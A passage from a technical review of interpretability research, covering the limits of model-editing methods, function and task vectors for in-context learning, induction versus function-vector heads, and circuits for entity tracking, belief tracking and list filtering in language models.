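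Newer methods haven't removed the problem. RoSE, the editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), outperformed AlphaEdit over short sequences of edits, but its overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a geometric reason for the damage. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. For a direction $k$, they divide the change that an edit causes, $c_k$, by the usual size of the signal there, $s_k$:

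$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

A change of 0.02 is negligible where the signal is usually around 10, but where the signal is usually 0.01, the change is twice its size. If successive edits shift the signal in the same direction, the distortion adds up. In tests by Ren and colleagues, larger distortions went with less reliable edits for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but the relationship for AlphaEdit was weak and could easily be due to chance (−0.20). Distortion and reliability both also change as edits accumulate, so even the strong correlations don't establish that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

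### Whether the new answer appears in free generation

CounterFact's success rates are based only on comparing the model's probabilities for two given answers, so the model never has to write one. Other editing tests check whether the model predicts the answer's tokens, but they often use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens regardless of what it would have written.

The answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which is three tokens if each name counts as one. If an edited model would begin with "Albert", an evaluation with teacher forcing counts that token as wrong, then replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next one. If the model then predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen" correctly, it scores two thirds. Without teacher forcing, it would have continued from "Albert" and might never have mentioned Röntgen.

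Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other habits had inflated the scores. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three established question sets and, for each model, used the questions it got wrong before editing. With 3,000 of these, they changed the usual test of Llama 3 (8B) into a realistic one in steps. Each row of the table adds a change to those in the rows above. The ROME column uses a corrected version of the method, and WISE is a method that stores edits in added parameters.

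| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

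Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by about eight points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by almost 23, because the usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Without that limit, edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One output correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as "April 1st" but added that the day ends at noon on 2 April. The extra text matters less for a program that needs only a name and could discard the rest than for a person reading the full reply.

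On the realistic test, six methods for editing Llama 2 (7B) had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% on ordinary editing tests. All six had looked nearly perfect on the ordinary tests, and all scored lower on the realistic one, but by very different amounts. ROME scored 58.5%, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in an external module, scored 1.2%.

The results were much worse after 1,000 edits in a row. Each of three models answered 0.1% of the questions correctly after editing with ROME, and no more than 0.2% after editing with MEMIT. With plain fine-tuning, they answered between 22.9% and 53.1% correctly. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in a single batch, as its designers intended, but it still scored below 30%.

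These figures are hard to reconcile with the 97.9% efficacy that Gupta and colleagues reported for corrected ROME after 5,000 edits. The lenient measure can't fully explain the gap. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the new answer was ahead of the old one by an average of 72 percentage points, while ROME scored at most 11.4% in Yang and colleagues' sequential tests, even with teacher forcing. The two groups also edited different models with different kinds of facts, which probably explains part of the gap.

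### Fact editing in 2026

Research on editing continues. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit to represent current methods, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) deal with long sequences of edits. But the evidence now favours storing new facts outside the weights as a way to keep a model's knowledge up to date.

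Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches with free generation, using models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B. Their external method, SCR, stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The table shows results after a sequence of edits for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
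|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model answered 8% of unrelated questions correctly, about half the unedited model's 15.5%. AlphaEdit did better on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the new answer in 69.5% of cases but got only 8.6% of the consequences right. AlphaEdit also left mathematical reasoning almost unharmed after 100 edits, whereas ROME reduced it nearly to zero.

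Reasoning models add another difficulty because an edit may make the next token correct, but the model can then recall the old fact while reasoning and return to it. In other cases, models have made up an explanation to fit the new answer.

An edited model still answers as fast as the original, while retrieval and longer prompts take extra time. Ren and colleagues caution against rejecting weight editing altogether and think it may work under carefully controlled conditions. It might suit a small number of corrections to a model that has to answer quickly, provided that someone tests the edited model in free generation.

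Bau's publication list shows a change of emphasis away from fact editing. The latest paper with fact editing in its title is the 2024 Mamba study, and the 2026 papers examine how models process lists, track beliefs and solve algebra problems from examples.

An edit can meet a lower standard in an experiment than in a product. The experimenter can make one change to a fresh copy of the model, so the damage caused by thousands of edits doesn't matter. Even a failed ripple effect can be informative. If the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still says it is in France, the model probably does not work out the country from the city when it answers. An experimenter would need to repeat this test over many facts and rule out general damage, because most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined were evasive or wrong answers rather than the original facts.

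## Extracting a function vector from examples in a prompt

A language model can take on a new task from examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning and, unlike editing a fact, it doesn't change the model's weights. Given "big : small, hot : cold, fast :", a model will usually answer "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model has to work out the task from the examples and bring that information to the last token, where it predicts the answer. Todd and colleagues found that the outputs of a few attention heads at that token add up to a usable representation of the task, which they named a function vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model carry out the task on a prompt that contains no examples.

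### From word pairs to a vector

They began with a cruder method. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts, averaged the hidden state at the last token after layer 12, and added this average at the same layer while the model processed a single new word. GPT-J then gave the antonym in 24.3% of cases. The hidden state therefore contains something about the task, mixed with much else. To separate the two, the researchers turned to the individual attention heads that bring information from the examples to the last token. For antonyms, the procedure is as follows:

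1. Write prompts with ten pairs of opposites and a query word, and keep those that the model answers correctly. Run the model on 100 of them and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "big" might be paired with "cold".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
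4. Repeat this for every head, average the results over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the antonym averages of the top heads.
6. Add this sum to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, and let the later layers finish the computation.

Let $\bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$ be the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ for task $t$. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ whose correct answer is $y$, the head's indirect effect is

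$$\text{IE}(\ell, j) = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If $A$ is the set of top-ranked heads, the function vector and the altered hidden state are

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The method combines several attention heads because each one has a small effect on its own. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 5.3 percentage points on average.

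The set $A$ is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. In GPT-J, $A$ contains ten of the 448 heads, mostly in the early-middle layers, chosen by their average effect over 18 tasks. For most tasks, accuracy levelled off at about ten heads. When the model reads a prompt with examples, these heads attend mainly to the examples' answers.

The heads are in different layers, but the sum of their average outputs is added to the running total at only one layer. As a check, Todd and colleagues also added each head's average output at its own layer, and this usually reached the same peak accuracy.

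### Accuracy in new contexts

The main tests cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The researchers inserted the vector about a third of the way through the network. The percentages include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Heads in the vector | Layer | Shuffled examples: without vector | With vector | No examples: without vector | With vector |
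|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 26 | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test with shuffled examples is easier than the one with no examples, because shuffled examples still show the model what kind of answer to give, such as a capital city. The vector then has to supply only the connection between question and answer, whereas without examples it must also supply the kind of answer. On 34 further tasks without examples, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 (70B).

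The vector also works in prompts that look quite different from its source. Across 20 other question-and-answer formats, adding the vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though accuracy varied widely between formats. In ordinary sentences such as 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector led GPT-J to write the opposite of the word within five tokens in 46–68% of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with at most 2.7% without the vector. GPT-J normally continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the French vector it wrote "tous les jours". Sometimes it then kept writing in French, so the vector contained more than a rule for translating single words.

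Most of the other vectors did worst after "When I think of x, I usually". The French translation vector succeeded in only 19.0% of these cases and the past tense vector in 16.1%. A likely reason is that the sentence continues with "think of" before it names anything, which uses up some of the five tokens.

In GPT-J, the function vectors for synonyms, athletes' sports, the sentiment of film reviews and lower-case first letters had little effect on accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. But a vector can have a partial effect that accuracy doesn't measure. When given the vector for translating into French, GPT-J still mistranslated "wolf", even though the vector had greatly raised the probability of "lou", the start of the correct "loup".

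The layer where the vector is inserted matters most for tasks whose answer doesn't appear in the prompt. For these tasks, the vector worked best in the early and middle layers, and its effect fell almost to zero about two thirds of the way through the network. In GPT-J, tasks that ask for an item from a list in the prompt were less sensitive to the layer.

### Reading the vector as words

Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector works only by making certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. They decoded each vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, as Geva and colleagues did with the hidden states of subjects. They then used gradient descent to build new vectors that decode to the same ranking, matching either the top 100 tokens or all of the roughly 50,000. If only the words mattered, the new vectors should work as well as the originals.

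| Task | Some of the top decoded tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "lesser", "counterpart", "negate" | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter" | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | Meaningless fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
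| Present to past | "received", "changed", "killed" | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | "cards", "stocks", "helmets" | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens were clearly not enough, except partly for capitals. The last column is harder to interpret. A complete ranking contains far more numbers than the vector, so a perfect match would almost determine the vector's direction. Some of the remaining loss may come from small errors in the match rather than from information that words cannot express.

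Two other results count against the simple explanation. If the vector only promoted certain words, it should work at least as well in the last layers, where it has almost no effect. And no fixed shift from one word to another can produce opposites. If adding $v$ turned "big" ($w$) into "small" ($w'$) and "small" back into "big", then

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w, \qquad \text{so} \quad 2v = 0$$

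A single function vector for antonyms can turn either word of a pair into the other, so the later layers must use it differently depending on the word. The same is true for sequences that return to their start, such as the months or the alphabet. With a vector for "next item", GPT-J answered "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", whereas without the vector it repeated the question.

The answers a vector promotes also depend on the query. Given "South Africa", the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3. The researchers concluded that a function vector triggers computations in later layers that perform the task, rather than performing it itself.

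### Adding and subtracting tasks

If vectors represent tasks, it may be possible to build a new task from old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first item, then combined them:

$$v^*_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

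The subtraction should cancel "first" and "copy" and leave "last" and "capital", so that the model answers "Paris". The table compares the composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with ordinary prompts containing ten examples. These figures include queries the model gets wrong.

| Task, applied to the last item | GPT-J: ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector | Llama 2 (70B): ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
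|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

Addition works best where the model might choose the word and transform it in separate steps, as the researchers suggest for capitals. The composed vector failed at French translation in both models, even though Llama 2 (70B) translated well from examples. But the extracted vector failed there too, so the problem may be with function vectors for this task more than with adding them. Addition failed more clearly on the capital task in Llama 2 (13B), where the extracted vector reached 73% and the composed one only 37%.

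### Task vectors, found independently

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), at Tel Aviv University and Google, reached a similar result with a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They used the whole hidden state at the last token instead of looking for particular heads. Their prompts end in an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To keep the vector independent of the real query, they gave the model the examples with an unrelated query, such as "Plum", and stored the state at the final arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples and replaced the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the stored one. They chose $L$ by testing each layer on separate data.

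Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using a vector in place of examples preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with examples. Without either, the models kept only 10–20% of that accuracy. The best layer was again an intermediate one.

These figures look better than those for function vectors in GPT-J, but the tasks differ, and Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer while Todd and colleagues used a fixed rule. Todd and colleagues also compared function vectors with averaged hidden states at layer 9 of GPT-J. On prompts without examples, function vectors scored 57.5% and the averages 9.5%. However, they added the average to the existing state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state, so the comparison doesn't show that task vectors are weaker. The main advantage of the function vector method is that it identifies which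 heads contribute.

Hendel and colleagues also tested conflicting instructions by giving a model examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. When the examples showed the last item of a list being picked and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first in 78% of cases. The inserted vector mostly overrode the examples, even though later layers could still access them.

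They note that their tasks were simple, with one-token answers, and that they could not explain how a model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model forms the vector as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) takes up a harder task, asking whether a function vector can make a model understand negated sentences it has not seen before.

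### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. When a token occurs a second time, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes that continuation more likely. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Of the ten heads that contribute to GPT-J's function vectors, only three behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

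In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To compute each head's induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first copy. The function-vector score was the indirect effect described above. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

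This relation can skew the results of an ablation test, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt ran the test again, and when they removed one kind of head, they kept the top 2% of the other kind. They replaced the outputs of the removed heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size.

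The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because their score measures whether a head helps with this type of task, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Using new tasks reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Still, if a head matters a great deal for learning from examples, removing it should hurt performance, and for most pure induction heads in the larger models, it didn't.

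The earlier work measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. So induction heads help a model use a long text, for instance when names recur, while function-vector heads matter more for inferring a task from examples.

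Pythia 2.8B, one of the 12 models, is an exception to the original result. Adding a function vector to a shuffled prompt did not restore the accuracy lost by shuffling there, though it did in most of the other models. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 2.8B's attention heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions each, compared with 128 in similar models.

### Copying words and copying meanings

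Ordinary induction copies one token at a time, so it cannot explain translation between words with different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word or name at once. They placed "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", after a string of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens and stopped just before "w" would come again. In a corrupted version, the first half contained different tokens, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers moved one head's output from the intact version into the corrupted one, added "w", and checked whether "ax" became more likely. A head that raises the probability of "ax" from a position before "w" provides information about more than the next token.

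The researchers call heads that score high on this test concept induction heads. These tend to attend to the end of a word, while heads that copy single tokens attend to the next token. The top heads of the two kinds overlapped little in the four models tested.

Ablation separated the two routes. In Llama 2 (7B), removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words, apparently by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it should have repeated exactly, and Llama 3 (8B) rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot". The pattern was less clear in Pythia and weaker for single-token words.

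Moving the outputs of concept heads between translation prompts tended to change the meaning of the model's answer, while moving those of function-vector heads tended to change the task. When the researchers moved concept-head outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for another word, Llama 2 tended to write "child" in Chinese. When they moved function-vector-head outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, it tended to translate the German prompt's own word into English. The division between the two kinds of head is not strict. In each of the two Llama models, one head scored highest on both measures.

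### Whether task learning grows out of copying

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction head had previously been a function-vector head. They conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as they take on more functions. But this does not explain well why function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal.

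They proposed removing induction heads during training to test the stepping-stone idea. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). Their training method, HAPAX, ignores a model's errors on any token that induction could predict, so training does less to encourage copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and copied much less, but they still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Strong induction is therefore unnecessary for this kind of learning, although the remaining heads could have served as a stepping stone.

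It is harder to rule out a broader version of the copying hypothesis, in which every form of in-context learning is copying at some level of abstraction. Translation, for example, might count as copying a meaning. *In-Context Algebra* (2025), which the group presented at ICLR 2026, examines this idea with transformers trained on algebra problems posed in the prompt. The models learned to copy answers they had already seen. They also learned what the paper calls commutative copying, which would let a model given $ab = c$ answer $ba$ with $c$. Neither result is surprising, because copying alone solves a large part of the training problems. Evidence for anything beyond copying has to come from problems that copying cannot solve, and the paper argues that reasoning from context does go further. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts in which copying a similar example and applying the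 supplied rules give different answers, and tracks both strategies through training.

### Instructions, examples and prompt formats

People more often describe a task than demonstrate it with examples. A 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors extracted from instructions come from a mostly different set of heads than those extracted from examples, even when the task is the same, such as giving a word's antonym. This suggests that a function vector may partly represent how the prompt presents the task.

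In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for something that instruction prompts and example prompts share. The study was led from Brown University, and Todd and Bau were among the co-authors. The team decoded the output of each head in Llama 3.1 (8B) into words and found that some heads, which they called lexical task heads, output words describing the task. For antonyms, these heads produce "opposite" or "reverse". One head produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer. On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a given task were the same for instructions and examples.

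The definition is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a prepared list for as few as 10% of the prompts. The intervention is therefore better evidence than the overlap. The researchers took the heads' average outputs from one kind of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts that gave only the query. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy to a similar extent, while outputs from a related task did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of normal performance across 17 tasks.

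These heads may also explain why a prompt's wording matters so much. Llama's accuracy on the same antonyms differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and did so more strongly. In one failure, the model should have named Dodge as the maker of the Bluesmobile but instead named the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*. Strengthening the heads' output corrected the answers to some failed prompts but not all, so a weak task signal is only one cause of failure.

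*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined how to predict whether a vector will transfer between formats. It tested 4,032 transfers, covering 12 tasks, six models and eight formats per task. An earlier finding had linked transfer to the angle between two vectors, but the link largely disappeared with more tasks. After accounting for the task, the angle explained at most another 1.1% of the variation. The paper's vectors are differences between average hidden states, so its results may not apply exactly to vectors made by summing head outputs.

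The study also compared steering, which adds a vector to change a model's behaviour, with the logit lens, which decodes intermediate hidden states into words. Steering often worked even when the lens could not find the correct answer at any intermediate layer, contrary to the study's initial hypothesis. The lens found the answer where steering failed in only three of 72 combinations of task and model. A safety monitor that relied on the logit lens could therefore miss a vector that was already changing the model's behaviour.

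## Tracing computations that take several steps

The heads behind a function vector all contribute to one sum at one token. In other tasks, the model must find one piece of information before it can look up the next. To explain these tasks, Bau's group looks for circuits, or connected sets of components. Identifying a circuit is a larger claim than identifying a single location, so it needs more tests. The circuit should perform the task without the rest of the model, and each part should carry the information attributed to it.

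### Finding what is in the box

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to remember what a text has said about each thing in it. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes in clauses such as "The apple is in Box F" and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing randomly among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The object comes before the box label in the list but after it in the unfinished sentence, so the model cannot just find an identical phrase and copy the next word.

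They located the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes only what one component passes to another. The replacement activation comes from a prompt with different boxes, labels and objects. The score of a path is the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

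If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, the score is −0.25. The search works backwards from the output, first finding the heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer, then the heads that feed into those, and so on. It found 90 heads in four groups, and the researchers dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance. That left 72, counting a head twice if it acts at two tokens.

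| Group, in order of processing | Where it acts | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The label "F" in the list | 5 | Collect information about the clause |
| Position detectors | The label "F" in the question | 20 | Find the object's position in the list |
| Position transmitters | Last token | 7 | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | Last token | 40 | Attend to the object and copy it |

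To find out what the heads carry, Prakash and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. In one prompt, Boxes X, Y and Z hold a document, a pot and a cross. In the other, Boxes A, B and C hold a book, a cup and a computer, and the question is about Box C. If the experimenter moves some heads' outputs from the second prompt to the first, heads that carry the object itself should make the model answer "computer", while heads that carry a position should make it answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt.

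Testing heads one by one would miss those that work only in combination. The researchers therefore trained a mask, a yes-or-no choice for every head, to find the set that best produced each predicted answer. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried its position. The structure readers fitted none of the hypotheses, so their name reflects only where they attend. The model passes along the object's position in the list for most of the chain and retrieves the word "apple" only at the end.

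The main test of the whole circuit is faithfulness, defined here as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. To measure it, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output and left the MLP layers intact. The circuit reached 66% accuracy, the same as the full model, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Removing the value fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the full model was still right 19% of the time without them. Without the position transmitters, the circuit scored 2% and the full model 23%. Heads outside the circuit can therefore perform part of the task, perhaps only when the usual heads are missing.

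### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, track boxes much better than the original. Fine-tuning could have given them a new mechanism or improved the old one. Prakash and colleagues first ran the original circuit, with the same heads, inside each fine-tuned model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
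|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with low-rank updates | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trained | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

They then gave the same prompt to two models and copied head outputs from one into the other. Llama-7B matched the fine-tuned models' accuracy when it received only their value fetchers' outputs. This shows that Llama-7B could use the imported outputs, although fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information. That is more informative than the gain in accuracy, which might be expected because these heads carry the answer. Importing the position transmitters' outputs also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, even though these heads mostly carry positions.

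Together, the experiments give good evidence that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also added to it. A separate search in Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 in the same roles. Keeping only the heads in Goat-7B's circuit raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 66% to 77%, so some of Llama-7B's other heads must normally reduce its accuracy. The experiments cover one task and three descendants of one model, and the researchers leave open whether fine-tuning usually works this way.

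### Looking up what a character believes

A model that tracks beliefs has to record what each character knows as well as where things are. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines this. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" if asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if asked what Bob believes it contains.

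The researchers propose that the model answers by means of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings over the payload. For the question about Carla's cup, the process has four steps:

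1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the marks of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". There they form the address, and the payload is coffee's own mark, "second drink".
3. It also copies the marks of Carla and the cup from the question to the last token, as pointers. They match the address at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink".
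4. "Second drink" becomes the pointer of another lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee".

This arrangement suits a model that processes text from left to right, because the question comes after the story. The model can store addresses while processing the story and look up the answer when it reaches the question.

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea". They took the hidden state at the last token of this prompt and inserted it into the original prompt, one layer at a time. If the state contained the drink itself, the model would answer "tea", but if it contained only "first drink", the model would answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, states from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while states after layer 56 produced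 "tea" in all 80 test cases. Since "beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts, the result is not explained well by general damage or simple copying.

Another test used two versions of a story that differ only in sentence order, so that coffee is the second drink in one and the first in the other. The researchers replaced the hidden states at both drinks with those of the same words in the other version. This changed only the drinks' marks and addresses, not the words, but the answer switched from "coffee" to "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. The marks of the characters and objects took effect mostly earlier, in layers 20 to 34, as the proposed sequence requires.

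If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla, he should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues took hidden states from such a story and inserted them into one where he cannot see her. Replacing the states of the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the states of the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. A lookback would produce this result, because changing just the address or just the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The experiments do not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves.

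All the test stories follow a few templates, and the researchers kept only those the model answered correctly. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds and don't explain its mistakes. The researchers also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and reported that the mechanism extends to BigToM, an existing set of belief stories. They cautioned that the findings concern computations and are not evidence of conscious reasoning.

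### Carrying a condition from one list to another

Some lookups depend on meaning. To find the fruit in a list, for example, a model has to check each item against a condition. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues found heads in Llama-70B that perform this check (*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, 2025, also presented at ICLR 2026).

An attention head computes a query vector $q$ at the current token and a key vector $k_i$ at each token it can attend to. These keys are separate from the keys of ROME's associative memory. The head's attention to token $i$ is

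$$\text{attention}_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. In the heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues call filter heads, the query at the end of the prompt represents the condition, and the keys represent the meanings of the items. To test this, they store the queries from a prompt that asks for the fruit in one list. They then insert them into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in another list, say "bus, peach, hammer". If the queries carry the condition, the model should answer "peach".

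Changing a single head usually had too little effect because other heads compensated. The researchers again trained a mask, now over the queries of all heads, and it selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. On 512 new examples, moving these heads' queries made the fruit the most probable item in 86.3% of cases. The success rate was still close to 80% when the list contained seven wrong items.

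The same heads also worked for other conditions. They moved a profession, such as "is an actor", in 83.6% of cases, the country of a landmark in 57.6% and a person's nationality in 50.4%. They worked for rhymes in only 4.1%, so they seem to handle meaning but not sound. The queries succeeded in 80% of cases even when the first list had no matching item, so they did not simply contain an answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick an item that met either condition in 65% of cases.

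To test the other half of the explanation, that keys carry the items' meanings, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the query for fruit and also swapped the keys of the peach and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). This supports the explanation, because the heads had selected the item by its swapped key.

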